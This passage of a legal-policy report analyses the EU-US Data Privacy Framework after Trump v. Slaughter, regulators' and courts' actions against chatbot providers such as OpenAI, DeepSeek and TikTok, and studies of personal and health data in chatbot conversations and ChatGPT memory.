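Christakis, Propp and Swire (2026) explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the DPF has a commercial side and a government-access side. On the commercial side, certified companies promise to follow privacy principles, supervised mainly by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The government-access side concerns surveillance, which was the Court's reason for striking down both earlier arrangements.

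Besides requiring surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, Executive Order 14086 lists the purposes for which agencies may collect signals intelligence. Its complaints system has two stages. Suppose the Munich patient suspects that an American agency has unlawfully obtained the discharge letter:

1. The patient complains to a German data protection authority and does not have to prove that an agency collected anything.
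2. The complaint goes to a civil liberties officer in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, who investigates and can order a remedy.
3. The patient can then ask the Data Protection Review Court to review the result. Three judges examine the classified material, and a special advocate argues the patient's side.
4. The judges' decision binds the agencies. The patient learns only that the review either found no violation or led to an order to correct one.

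The Review Court is part of the Justice Department. According to Christakis and his co-authors, the US government did not use ordinary federal courts because a person has to show a concrete injury to sue there, and many Europeans could not show one in a privacy case.

A Justice Department regulation protects the Review Court's independence. The Attorney General chooses judges from outside the government for fixed, renewable terms, may not supervise their daily work, and can remove them only for reasons such as misconduct or incapacity. As written, these rules answer each of the Court's objections to the Ombudsperson. But a president can revoke an executive order, so the guarantees are less permanent than those in an act of Congress.

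### Why the General Court upheld the DPF

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, to annul the Commission's decision on the DPF. He argued that the Review Court was not independent and that US agencies could collect data in bulk without prior authorisation.

The General Court rejected the challenge on September 3, 2025. To assess the judges' independence, it looked at the guarantees protecting them rather than at who had created their court. A foreign system needs safeguards equivalent to the EU's, but not the same institutions. The Commission must monitor US law and can suspend or repeal its decision if the guarantees disappear.

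The General Court read *Schrems II* as requiring at least judicial review of bulk collection afterwards, which the Review Court could provide, but not approval in advance.

The General Court judged the EU-US Data Privacy Framework as it stood when the Commission adopted it in July 2023, as is normal when someone asks an EU court to annul a decision. It therefore did not decide whether the safeguards would survive a change of US president.

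Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice, which will now review an EU-US transfer deal for the third time (Newman, 2026, *Microsoft allowed to intervene in EU-US data transfer framework appeal*). Two Microsoft executives explain in *Protecting privacy as a fundamental right while supporting transatlantic data flows* (Palmer and Benn, 2026) that the outcome will decide whether the company and its business customers can keep using the DPF. The Court accepted this as a direct interest in the case and allowed Microsoft to intervene in support of the Commission.

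### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. The removal notice to one of them gave no specific cause and described their continued service as inconsistent with the administration's priorities, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini. By statute, a president could remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Slaughter sued.

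On June 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled for Trump. It held that Congress cannot stop the president from removing FTC commissioners, because the FTC exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 judgment that had protected the commissioners from removal.

The ruling matters in Europe because the European Commission had relied on that protection. The DPF decision refers to the FTC 259 times, according to noyb's *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). It also describes the FTC as independent and cites the limits on removing its commissioners (Dvoretzky, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions for EU-US Data Transfers*, 2026).

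In a letter to the Commission, noyb's *EU-US Data Transfers in light of the Trump v. Slaughter decision* (2026), Schrems argued that the DPF had lost its legal basis. The argument runs as follows:

1. The EU treaties and the Charter require an independent authority to supervise data protection.
2. A country with essentially equivalent protection must therefore have one too.
3. The Commission treated the FTC as that authority, and no other US body has comparably broad powers to enforce the DPF.
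4. The US Constitution, as the Supreme Court now interprets it, does not allow the FTC to be independent of the president.

Schrems concluded that EU and US constitutional law now conflict and that the conflict would outlast the Trump administration. Ending it would take either a unanimous change to the EU treaties or a change to the US Constitution or its interpretation. He urged the Commission to repeal the DPF decision with a transition period and wrote that noyb planned to sue.

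EU case law supports the importance Schrems gives to dismissal. In 2014, the Court of Justice held that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. A supervisor who can lose the job at any time may try to please the government. But the Court was applying the rules for EU members, and a foreign country's system only has to be equivalent.

The EDPB was more cautious than noyb. In a July 31 letter titled *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*, the Board's chair, Talus (2026), reminded the Commission that Article 45(2)(b) of the GDPR makes independent supervision a key element of any adequacy assessment. Talus asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affects the DPF, but did not call for the DPF's repeal.

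### The case for keeping the framework

US and EU officials defended the DPF at a conference in November (Duball, 2026, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*). Alex Greenstein, who directs the DPF at the US Department of Commerce, saw no practical effect from the litigation because the FTC can still punish companies that break their promises. Greenstein added that few complaints should reach the FTC. A person complains first to the company, then to an independent dispute body, and can finally go to binding arbitration.

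This is a good answer to the claim that the DPF has stopped working, but not to the legal objection, because the FTC can have all its former powers and still be subject to the president's control. Private dispute bodies can settle a patient's complaint, but they cannot replace a public authority that investigates companies on its own initiative.

Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the DPF and did not affect SCCs. The Commission was still assessing the ruling with US officials.

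noyb also argues that *Slaughter* applies to the Data Protection Review Court. If Congress cannot create an independent executive body, Schrems reasons, neither can a president's order. Christakis and his co-authors give three reasons why this does not follow:

- *Slaughter* limits the power of Congress over the president. It does not prevent the executive from limiting itself, and the Supreme Court has long held that the executive must follow its own regulations while they are in force.
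- The Supreme Court expressly left open whether judges of courts outside the ordinary judiciary can have protection against removal.
- The Review Court's judges have narrow duties and the Attorney General appoints them, which probably makes them "inferior officers". The Supreme Court did not overrule its earlier decisions allowing such officers protection against dismissal.

The three authors had argued for this design in 2022, so they are defending their own idea. Even so, their reading of *Slaughter* is more convincing than noyb's. It does not answer noyb's older objection that a president can revoke Executive Order 14086, because they defend the guarantees only for as long as the order and the regulation remain in force. The General Court accepted guarantees of this kind, but the Court of Justice has not yet ruled on them.

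The commercial side of the DPF is therefore the more exposed to *Slaughter*. The three authors leave the FTC's position for a separate analysis.

The Latombe appeal may not settle the matter. Dvoretzky and colleagues expect it to give the Court an opportunity to strike down the DPF, but the Court may consider only the situation in July 2023. A new case from Schrems could avoid that limit. *Schrems I* began with a complaint to a regulator, and the Court held in that case that it must also consider events since the Commission adopted the decision under challenge.

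As of November 19, 2026, the EU-US Data Privacy Framework was in force with more than 3,700 participants. The Court of Justice had not decided the Latombe appeal, and Schrems had not filed the new case.

### Section 702 and its oversight board

Congress let section 702, the surveillance law at the centre of *Schrems II*, lapse on June 12, 2026, but collection continues. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), existing court orders and instructions to providers stay in force until they expire. McDaniel (2026) reported in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that people on all sides of the debate expected any challenge by companies to fail.

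The special court reportedly approved the programme for another year in March 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, an American legal institute, calculates that collection can continue until March 17, 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). US intelligence agencies estimate that they had 349,823 targets under section 702 in 2025. They select targets by email address or phone number, so an ordinary patient is unlikely to be one. But they also collect what other people write to a target.

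If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target after that date, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. This would remove one of the Court's main objections in *Schrems II*, which was that a whole programme could be approved at once. It would not affect collection abroad under Executive Order 12333. Two senior Republican senators have urged the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

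Congress may well restore section 702 first. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported on November 18, when the question was still open, that supporters wanted to attach it to the annual defence bill. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, both Democrats, among those pressing for renewal.

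The main dispute is whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected data for Americans' communications. Even if Congress adds that requirement, it will not protect the Munich patient, who is not American.

Oversight has weakened in the meantime. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board examines US surveillance programmes, and Executive Order 14086 encourages it to review the new complaints system every year. Trump fired two of its members without cause, according to *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog* (James, 2026), and the dispute is in court. The board does not decide individual complaints, so the Review Court can work without it. But outsiders see almost nothing of the Review Court's secret proceedings, and without the board's reviews the Commission has a harder time knowing whether the system works.

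### What invalidation would mean for a clinic

Suppose a clinic in Vienna uses an American chatbot to write discharge letters and relies on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework (DPF) for the data transfers. If the Court struck down the DPF, the clinic might have no time to adapt. In *Schrems II*, the Court refused to keep Privacy Shield in force for a transition period, reasoning that the GDPR's exceptions for particular transfers prevented a legal vacuum. Those exceptions are poorly suited to a tool that doctors use every day.

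The clinic would first check its contract for SCCs. OpenAI and Anthropic include them in their business terms, as Google and Microsoft did in 2025. Dvoretzky and colleagues say it is common to keep SCCs alongside the DPF, so a clinic using one of the large providers would probably have nothing new to sign. A smaller chatbot company might have only its DPF certification, and the clinic would then have to sign SCCs with it or stop sending patient data.

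The clinic would now need a transfer impact assessment, and it would have to correct its privacy notice and its records. It would also have to ask whether its provider had relied on the DPF to pass text to other American companies.

If the Court struck down the DPF only because the FTC is not independent, the SCCs would have a good chance of surviving. Christakis and his co-authors point out that SCCs never depended on the FTC. The patient can enforce parts of the contract directly, and the clinic's own regulator supervises the clinic. The safeguards in Executive Order 14086 also apply to data sent under SCCs, and the complaints system would not automatically end with the DPF.

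Even then, the clinic could not reuse an old assessment unchanged. WSGR Data Advisor notes that companies doing these assessments have generally assumed that an independent FTC enforces privacy law against the American recipient. The clinic would have to drop that assumption and explain why the contract and European supervision are enough without an independent FTC.

If the Court instead found the surveillance safeguards or the Review Court inadequate, the same objection would apply to the SCCs, because the clinic's assessment would rest on the safeguards the Court had rejected. Encryption would not solve the problem, because an ordinary hosted model needs readable text.

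After *Schrems II*, Meta kept sending European Facebook users' data to the United States under SCCs with extra safeguards. In May 2023 the Irish regulator found these insufficient, fined Meta €1.2 billion and ordered it to suspend the transfers. This decision came almost three years after the judgment, so regulators would probably not fine a clinic within a week of a similar ruling. However, a clinic that kept sending diagnoses without a valid assessment would be breaking the law from the first day.

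The Munich hospital would have fewer options than the clinic in Vienna, because section 393 of Book V of the Social Code requires an adequacy decision. SCCs would not help, whatever the Court's reason. The hospital would have to stop using the American servers at once. It could move the chats to servers that only people in Europe can access, or run a model on its own laptops.

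## Regulators' decisions and court orders about chatbots

The Court of Justice's rulings on Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield decided which legal routes were open for transferring personal data to the United States. Regulators and national courts have dealt with individual services and how their operators handled people's conversations. Their decisions are good evidence of what gets a company into trouble, and can be used to consider, case by case, whether the same trouble would have arisen if the model had run on the user's device.

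### Italy and ChatGPT

On March 20, 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI confirmed that users might also have seen paying customers' names, email addresses, and the last four digits and expiry dates of their cards. The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an investigation after reading about the bug in the press. On March 30, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024).

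The block lasted about a month. On April 11 the Garante set nine conditions for suspending it, most of them due by April 30. OpenAI had to explain how it trained its models on personal data, let people object to that use even if they had never used ChatGPT, and correct or erase false statements about people on request. It could no longer treat its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their chats. After OpenAI chose legitimate interest as the basis instead and added an age question, the Garante let ChatGPT return, as IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reports.

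The Garante continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated November 2, 2024, and announced that December. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media. The Garante had found five breaches, and on-device inference would have prevented only some of them.

| Breach found by the Garante | Would on-device inference have avoided it? |
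|---|---|
| OpenAI did not notify the Garante of the March 2023 bug | Yes for the chat titles, which got mixed up because many users shared one service. No for the card details, which a company holds for any paid account |
| OpenAI had not identified a legal basis before it began training on personal data | Only for training on users' chats. OpenAI also trained on public web pages and licensed text |
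| The privacy policy did not explain enough | Partly. People whose data were in the training text would still need an explanation |
| OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages | Partly. The developer would not receive a child's chats, but the child could still get unsuitable answers |
| OpenAI did not carry out an earlier information campaign as ordered | No. This breach had nothing to do with where the model ran |

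On March 18, 2026, a judge in Rome annulled the Garante's whole decision, including the fine, because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction when it issued the decision (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company established in one EU country normally answers to that country's regulator for processing that affects several countries. OpenAI had founded an Irish subsidiary four days after the bug. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had formally opened its case.

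The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches that were over by that date, and it sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge rejected the distinction. A 2019 EDPB opinion gives the new lead regulator any case without a final decision. If jurisdiction depended on whether a breach was finished or continuing, a court would have to examine the breach before knowing which regulator could investigate it. Other European regulators had already passed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

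The judge upheld the first of OpenAI's ten objections and did not consider the other nine. The ruling therefore does not settle whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully, and the annulled fine is no longer good evidence of a violation. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish regulator to take up the allegations.

Findings of this kind matter even to a hospital that never uses ChatGPT. OpenAI has offered downloadable models since August 2025, and the EDPB expects a hospital that installs one to check for such findings. The Italian finding is no longer conclusive, and it concerned older models.

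A national regulator can still take provisional measures in an emergency, even against a company with an establishment in Ireland, so another sudden block like the one in 2023 is possible.

### DeepSeek in Italy, Berlin and South Korea

The operators of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot that briefly overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded iPhone app, had no establishment in the EU, so any member state's regulator could act against them. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked them for information on January 28, 2025. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed the app from Italian app stores and were not subject to GDPR.

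The Garante found that the website still worked in Italy and that registered users could still log in. On January 30 it ordered the companies to stop processing the data of people in Italy immediately, with no end date. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) lists the breaches: the companies had not answered its main questions, had no representative in the EU, and had a privacy policy that was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of the data. The order also treats the storage of chats in China as a breach of Article 32, the GDPR's rule on security.

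The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) based its case on Chapter V instead. In June 2025 it found that DeepSeek was breaking Article 46(1) by transferring users' data to China without adequate safeguards. The European Commission has made no adequacy decision for China. DeepSeek had not shown that the data were protected there to an EU standard, and Chinese authorities have extensive rights of access to data that Chinese companies hold.

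The Berlin commissioner's finding on DeepSeek is compatible with the EDPB's test. Under that test, a message that a user in Berlin types to DeepSeek is not itself a transfer. But the commissioner found that DeepSeek passed the data on to Chinese processors, and that step can be a transfer. The Berlin finding is more useful for other cases than the Garante's, because the Garante did not explain what made storage in China insecure.

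The commissioner had asked DeepSeek on May 6 to withdraw its app from German app stores, stop the transfers or make them lawful. When it did none of these, she reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Matussek reports in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal* that a fine would have been hard to collect in China.

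Apple and Google refused to block the app. At the end of 2025, the commissioner planned to file a complaint against the refusal and, if that failed, possibly start a dispute settlement procedure. Her annual report, the *Jahresbericht der Berliner Beauftragten für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit zum 31. Dezember 2025*, describes these plans. So no court has reviewed her finding, and at that point it had not stopped downloads of the app.

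South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further with its investigation because DeepSeek cooperated. It found that between January 15 and February 15, 2025, DeepSeek had sent users' data to three companies in China and one in the United States without asking for consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. One of the companies, Volcano, an affiliate of TikTok's parent company ByteDance, received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek said it used Volcano's cloud to improve security and the user experience. The commission considered sending the prompts unnecessary for those purposes, and DeepSeek stopped sending them on April 10.

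The commission estimated that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million people, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The figure is probably too high. DeepSeek had about 50,000 users a day, which over 30 days adds up to 1.5 million, so the commission seems to have counted someone who came back every day as 30 people.

DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February and resumed them on April 28, with a Korean privacy policy and a way to refuse both the transfers and the use of prompts for training. The commission had also told DeepSeek to have the prompts at Volcano deleted. An official said at the time that the commission had not yet been able to verify the deletion, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

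All three regulators' decisions concerned the hosted service. DeepSeek also publishes its models for anyone to download (datenschutz notizen, *Italian Data Protection Authority bans DeepSeek for Italian market*). A downloaded model does not itself send data to China, though the software running it could. The Garante's order covers only processing within the DeepSeek service, so a clinic in Rome could run a downloaded model on its own machines without breaking the order.

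The practical obstacle to running DeepSeek's R1 on a laptop is its size. The model, which made DeepSeek famous in January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up about 335 GB, far more than a laptop's memory. DeepSeek also released smaller versions that fit on a laptop, and a hospital could run the full model on its own server.

### TikTok and remote access from China

The most detailed recent decision on access from abroad concerns the video app TikTok. On May 2, 2025, the Irish DPC announced fines of €530 million against TikTok. Of this, €485 million was for unlawful transfers to China and €45 million was for not telling users about them, according to Simmons & Simmons' *International data transfers* (2026). The DPC also ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers within six months.

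TikTok maintained during the inquiry that it did not store European users' data in China, but staff there could open the data remotely. The DPC treated this access as a transfer, as the EDPB's guidelines do. According to the Irish High Court's summary in *Tiktok Technology Limited & Anor v Data Protection Commission* (2025), the DPC found that TikTok had not ensured protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. TikTok had identified Chinese counter-espionage and anti-terrorism laws that differ materially from EU standards, but had not properly assessed how they affected the data. Simmons & Simmons' *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* (2025) describes the decision as the first on transfers to China and the first on remote access rather than storage.

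*Ireland's DPC finalizes TikTok decision with potential data transfer ban*, by Duball, reports that shortly before the decision, TikTok told the DPC that some European data had been stored in China after all. TikTok had assured the regulator otherwise for years before it discovered the error. The DPC opened a second inquiry into this storage in July 2025. A hospital that relies on a provider's promise of European storage should consider that the provider itself may be mistaken.

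TikTok appealed, which under Irish law automatically suspended the fines but not the order to stop the transfers, as Irish Legal News' *High Court* explains. The High Court suspended that order too in November 2025, and the Supreme Court left the suspension in place on April 30, 2026. By then, the High Court had heard the appeal but not decided it. According to RTÉ, TikTok says that the Chinese authorities have never asked it for European users' data, and that the DPC did not take full account of security measures TikTok introduced in 2023, including independent monitoring of remote access.

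Even if TikTok wins, it may win because of the quality of its safeguards, not because remote access isn't a transfer. A chatbot provider with servers in Frankfurt and engineers abroad should therefore assume that the engineers' access counts as a transfer. If the model runs on a hospital laptop, the same question arises only if the app's maker provides remote support from abroad.

### The New York Times and the deleted chats

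The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they infringed its copyright by training models on its articles and that ChatGPT could reproduce those articles. In US lawsuits, each side has to preserve relevant evidence and hand it over on request, a process called discovery. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's records to see how often it gave users text from their articles. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to delete their chats.

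On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to keep all output data it would otherwise delete. This included chats users had asked OpenAI to delete and data privacy laws might require it to erase. OpenAI objected, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. The court refused to let a ChatGPT user join the case to protect his own chats.

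The order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts (Team is now called Business), and API customers without zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu and API customers with zero data retention were exempt, so the order did not affect a hospital's Enterprise accounts. But if one of the hospital's doctors had pasted a discharge letter into a personal account that June and deleted the chat within a minute, OpenAI would still have kept a copy. It held such data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open.

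OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved in October. OpenAI then resumed erasing deleted chats within 30 days. It still had to keep the data it had already saved and continue preserving data from certain accounts the publishers had identified.

In a second dispute, the publishers asked OpenAI to hand over a sample of 120 million ChatGPT conversations, and OpenAI proposed 20 million. OpenAI later offered to search those 20 million and hand over only the ones that involved the publishers' work, arguing that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case. On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to remove identifying details and produce all 20 million. Stein upheld the order on January 5, 2026.

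The judges reasoned that conversations without newspaper text also mattered, because OpenAI's fair use defence depends partly on what people do with ChatGPT. They thought the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting who could see the material protected users' privacy sufficiently. OpenAI had cited an earlier case about secretly recorded phone calls, but Stein found the comparison weak because ChatGPT's users had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily.

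The sample consists of whole consumer conversations from December 2022 to November 2024. Identifying details are harder to remove from whole conversations than from single messages, since a user may mention an employer in the first message and an illness in the ninth. Even if the filter failed in only one conversation in 10,000, the publishers' lawyers and experts would receive 2,000 conversations that could identify someone. The lawyers and experts are forbidden to misuse the conversations, but the users will probably never know that theirs were shared.

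### A court order against a right to erasure

For European users, the first order conflicted with the right to erasure. The exception for legal obligations covers only those under EU or member state law, so an American court order does not qualify. The exception for legal claims is more likely to apply because GDPR does not limit it to European courts, but it covers only what is necessary for the claim. OpenAI would have had difficulty showing that a copyright case about newspapers required it to keep every deleted chat, including one about a patient in Munich, especially since it had told the court that the order went too far.

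Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign judgment ordering a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, unless the company has another ground for the transfer under Chapter V. US courts do not treat such rules as decisive. In a 1987 case about a French aircraft maker, the US Supreme Court held that a foreign law against disclosure does not take away a US court's power to order it.

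A company with users in Europe and a lawsuit in New York can therefore face conflicting duties. OpenAI told users that it was complying with the order because it had to, while challenging it. This was probably the realistic choice because a New York judge can punish disobedience within weeks, while a European complaint takes years. Storing the chats separately eased the conflict because nobody could use them for anything else in the meantime, but OpenAI still kept them.

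A preservation order is easier to reconcile with HIPAA, which requires a business associate to return or destroy PHI only if that is feasible. A provider under such an order could therefore comply with both.

Neither order would have covered a user's chats if the model had run on the user's device. A hospital sued by a patient may still have to suspend automatic deletion on its laptops, but that lawsuit is between the patient and the hospital. In the New York case, millions of people's conversations became evidence in a dispute between companies over newspaper articles.

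### American enforcement on health data

The HIPAA cases most relevant to chatbots involve older technology. In 2016, Oregon Health & Science University paid $2.7 million in a settlement that covered both stolen laptops and patient data stored in a cloud service without a business associate agreement. The cloud storage is the closest match to a doctor entering patient data into a personal chatbot account, which also lacks that agreement. Running the model on the device would avoid this problem but make it more likely that patient data is exposed when a device is stolen.

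The number of published HIPAA settlements is a poor measure of how hospitals use chatbots. HHS opens an investigation into every reported breach that affects 500 people or more, but a doctor who pastes one letter into a chatbot affects one patient. The hospital may never find out, and HHS resolves most of its investigations without a public penalty. Cases also take a long time. Lifespan's took about three years, so a chatbot breach from 2025 might become public in 2028.

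In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose generative AI summarises patients' records for hospital staff, a use closer to the discharge letter. The state alleged that Pieces had made misleading claims about how rarely these summaries contained invented facts. The company denied wrongdoing and agreed to explain the product's limits to customers. Invented facts would also be a concern with a small model on a laptop, perhaps a greater one.

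The FTC has investigated chatbot companies under its general power to stop unfair and deceptive practices. In July 2023 it sent OpenAI a long list of questions, some about the March 2023 bug that had alarmed the Garante. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and what they do with personal information from conversations. The 2025 inquiry is a study, so it need not lead to charges.

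A 2023 FTC settlement shows what charges against a chatbot provider might look like. BetterHelp, an online counselling service with human therapists, agreed to pay $7.8 million after the FTC alleged that it had shared users' health information with Facebook and other advertising companies despite promising to keep it private. Moving the counselling onto the user's phone would not have prevented this, because the app could still have sent the data to advertisers.

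The other settlement concerned Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. The FTC and the Justice Department alleged that Amazon kept children's voice recordings indefinitely, and that when parents asked it to delete them, it sometimes deleted the audio but kept the transcripts. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million. If the assistant had recognised speech on the device and sent nothing out, Amazon would not have received the recordings.

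### How far these cases can be trusted as a guide

Regulators tend to choose cases about famous products. The Garante began its ChatGPT case after newspaper reports and questioned DeepSeek within days of its becoming popular. A little-known chatbot with worse privacy practices might run for years without any regulator contacting its provider, so a hospital cannot use these cases to judge which providers are safest.

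Many decisions also fail or stall. The largest fine against a chatbot was overturned on jurisdictional grounds, Berlin's notice did not persuade the app stores to act, and the TikTok decision is suspended. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the record in its subtitle as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That undercounts the fines, since the Garante also fined Luka, the American developer of the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million in 2025.

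Quick, informal pressure has changed more than fines have. Within about a month of the Italian block, OpenAI had given Europeans a form to opt out of having their data used for training. DeepSeek stopped sending Korean prompts to Volcano before the commission had published its findings.

The record also overrepresents hosted services, because a failure on one laptop usually can't cause the scandal that a failure at a service with millions of users can. If a local chat app exposes a clinic's letters, one regulator may receive a single breach report. If this happens to someone at home, GDPR's household exemption may apply and there may be nobody to report it. Even an absence of cases about local models would therefore be weak evidence of how well people protect the chats on them.

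## Measurements of chatbots and local models in use

Researchers have studied everyday chatbot use more directly than regulators have. They have read chats that people donated, captured the traffic that leaves a browser, and scanned the internet for local models that strangers can reach. These methods provide good evidence of what people type and what leaves their devices, but they cannot show what happens inside a provider's servers.

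### What people type

*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) used commercial software to look for personal details in a sample of 5,000 English chatbot conversations, each from a different internet address. The software flagged something in more than 70% of them. The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations whose users got free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models in return for letting researchers record and share their chats. WildChat's creators had already tried to remove personal details from the collection.

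That figure overstates how much people revealed about themselves. Most of the flags were names of people and organisations, and many users were asking for stories, so the software could flag fictional people as well as real ones. It also mistook pieces of code for web addresses. But it missed drug habits and sexual preferences, which are not on any list of identifiers. When the team had GPT-4 sort the chats by topic, almost 15% touched on a sensitive subject of this kind, and 4.1% concerned health care. The researchers checked 20 chats per topic and found that GPT-4 was right 87% of the time on average, but they checked only chats it had labelled as sensitive, so they could not tell how many sensitive chats it had missed.

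WildChat's users were not typical either. They needed no account and did not deal with OpenAI directly, which may have attracted people with something to hide. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) also reports that heavy users are overrepresented in WildChat compared with a random sample of Microsoft's Copilot users.

Some of the chats were clearly for work. One user included a student's marks when asking for a recommendation letter. Another pasted in a message about a negotiated price that named the people involved. Neither employer had probably approved a free research chatbot for this. These chats show that people take other people's data to outside chatbots, but not how many hospital staff do so, because a doctor's personal account looks like anyone else's in a chat log. A hospital could survey its staff, though some would not admit to breaking the rules. It could also check its network for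 visits to chatbot sites, but that would miss doctors who use their own phones.

Newer studies avoid some of WildChat's problems by using complete ChatGPT histories that users export and donate. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used a language model to label 1,242,109 messages from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, and found personal information in 34.5% of them. A quarter of those messages concerned work or education. The typical user first disclosed something personal within the first 14% of their history and kept doing so throughout. People with the most embarrassing histories may have declined to donate them, so the true share could be higher.

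Estimates for health information vary more than tenfold. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) used largely the same donated chats but counted conversations instead of messages. It also counted a user's age, job, diet or sleep as health information if it came up in connection with health. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) counted turns, each usually a message and its reply.

| Study | What counted as health information | Share |
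|---|---|---|
| Mireshghallah and colleagues | Health care as a topic | 4.1% of conversations |
| Zaman and Garimella | Physical health, diagnoses and mental health, but not mood | 1.8% of messages |
| Zaman and Hoque | Also age, job and lifestyle in a health context | 21.3% of conversations |
| *Bowling with ChatGPT* | Health information of any kind | 11.7% of turns |

The 21.3% figure is the most likely to mislead, because only about a sixth of those conversations, or 3.4% of all conversations in the study, were mainly about symptoms or vital signs. But even the lowest estimate, 1.8%, matters for a large provider. If a service received a billion messages a day, 18 million of them would concern health, and the provider would need a lawful basis under GDPR for handling them.

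Zaman and Garimella also removed every message in which users stated their age, gender, religion, ethnicity or family role, and asked a language model to guess each user's age group, gender and country from the rest. It guessed the country correctly for 95% of the Indian users but only 53% of the Pakistani ones, often mistaking the others for Americans or Britons. It guessed gender correctly for 89% of the men and half of the women, and placed nobody over 45 in the right age group. Overall, it got gender right about 76% of the time, compared with 66% for guessing "man" every time.

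The researchers' experiment shows that removing names and direct statements from chat logs leaves a good deal of information about a person in the text. Their conclusion that anonymised chat logs are an illusion goes further than the experiment supports, because knowing that someone is a man in India does not identify him. The remaining information is still a reason for caution about the 20 million ChatGPT conversations that a New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over with identifying details removed.

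### What ChatGPT saves to memory

The exported files also include the entries ChatGPT has saved to its memory. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 entries from 80 users, most of them in the United States and Europe. Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of these entries. Zaman and Hoque found almost the same share, 4.6%, among 7,051 entries. Both teams searched users' messages for phrases such as "remember this", so they will have missed some unusually worded requests, but too few to change the finding much.

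OpenAI tells users in its documentation that ChatGPT may save useful details "without you needing to ask", as Dash and colleagues point out. Saving details unasked therefore does not contradict the documentation, although Zaman and Hoque contrast it with a help page where OpenAI tells users they are in control of what ChatGPT remembers.

OpenAI indicates in its documentation that it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asks. However, Dash and colleagues found sensitive data of the kinds listed in Article 9 of GDPR in 7% of the memory entries, most often about health, and 35% of the participants had health information in memory. OpenAI's statement about training is not a guarantee, but a failure that affects about a third of participants is more than occasional.

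The exact percentages are less reliable, because language models did the labelling in both studies. Dash and colleagues found that the model's labels matched those of human readers 74% of the time on average. Their finding that 28% of entries contain personal data is also too low in legal terms, because an entry stored under someone's account relates to that person even if it contains no name.

Zaman and Hoque, by contrast, probably overcount. They report health information in 2,899 entries, or 41%, but the same model gave 5,760 of the 7,051 entries its lowest privacy risk score, meaning no risk. At least 1,608 of the "health" entries must therefore have received that score.

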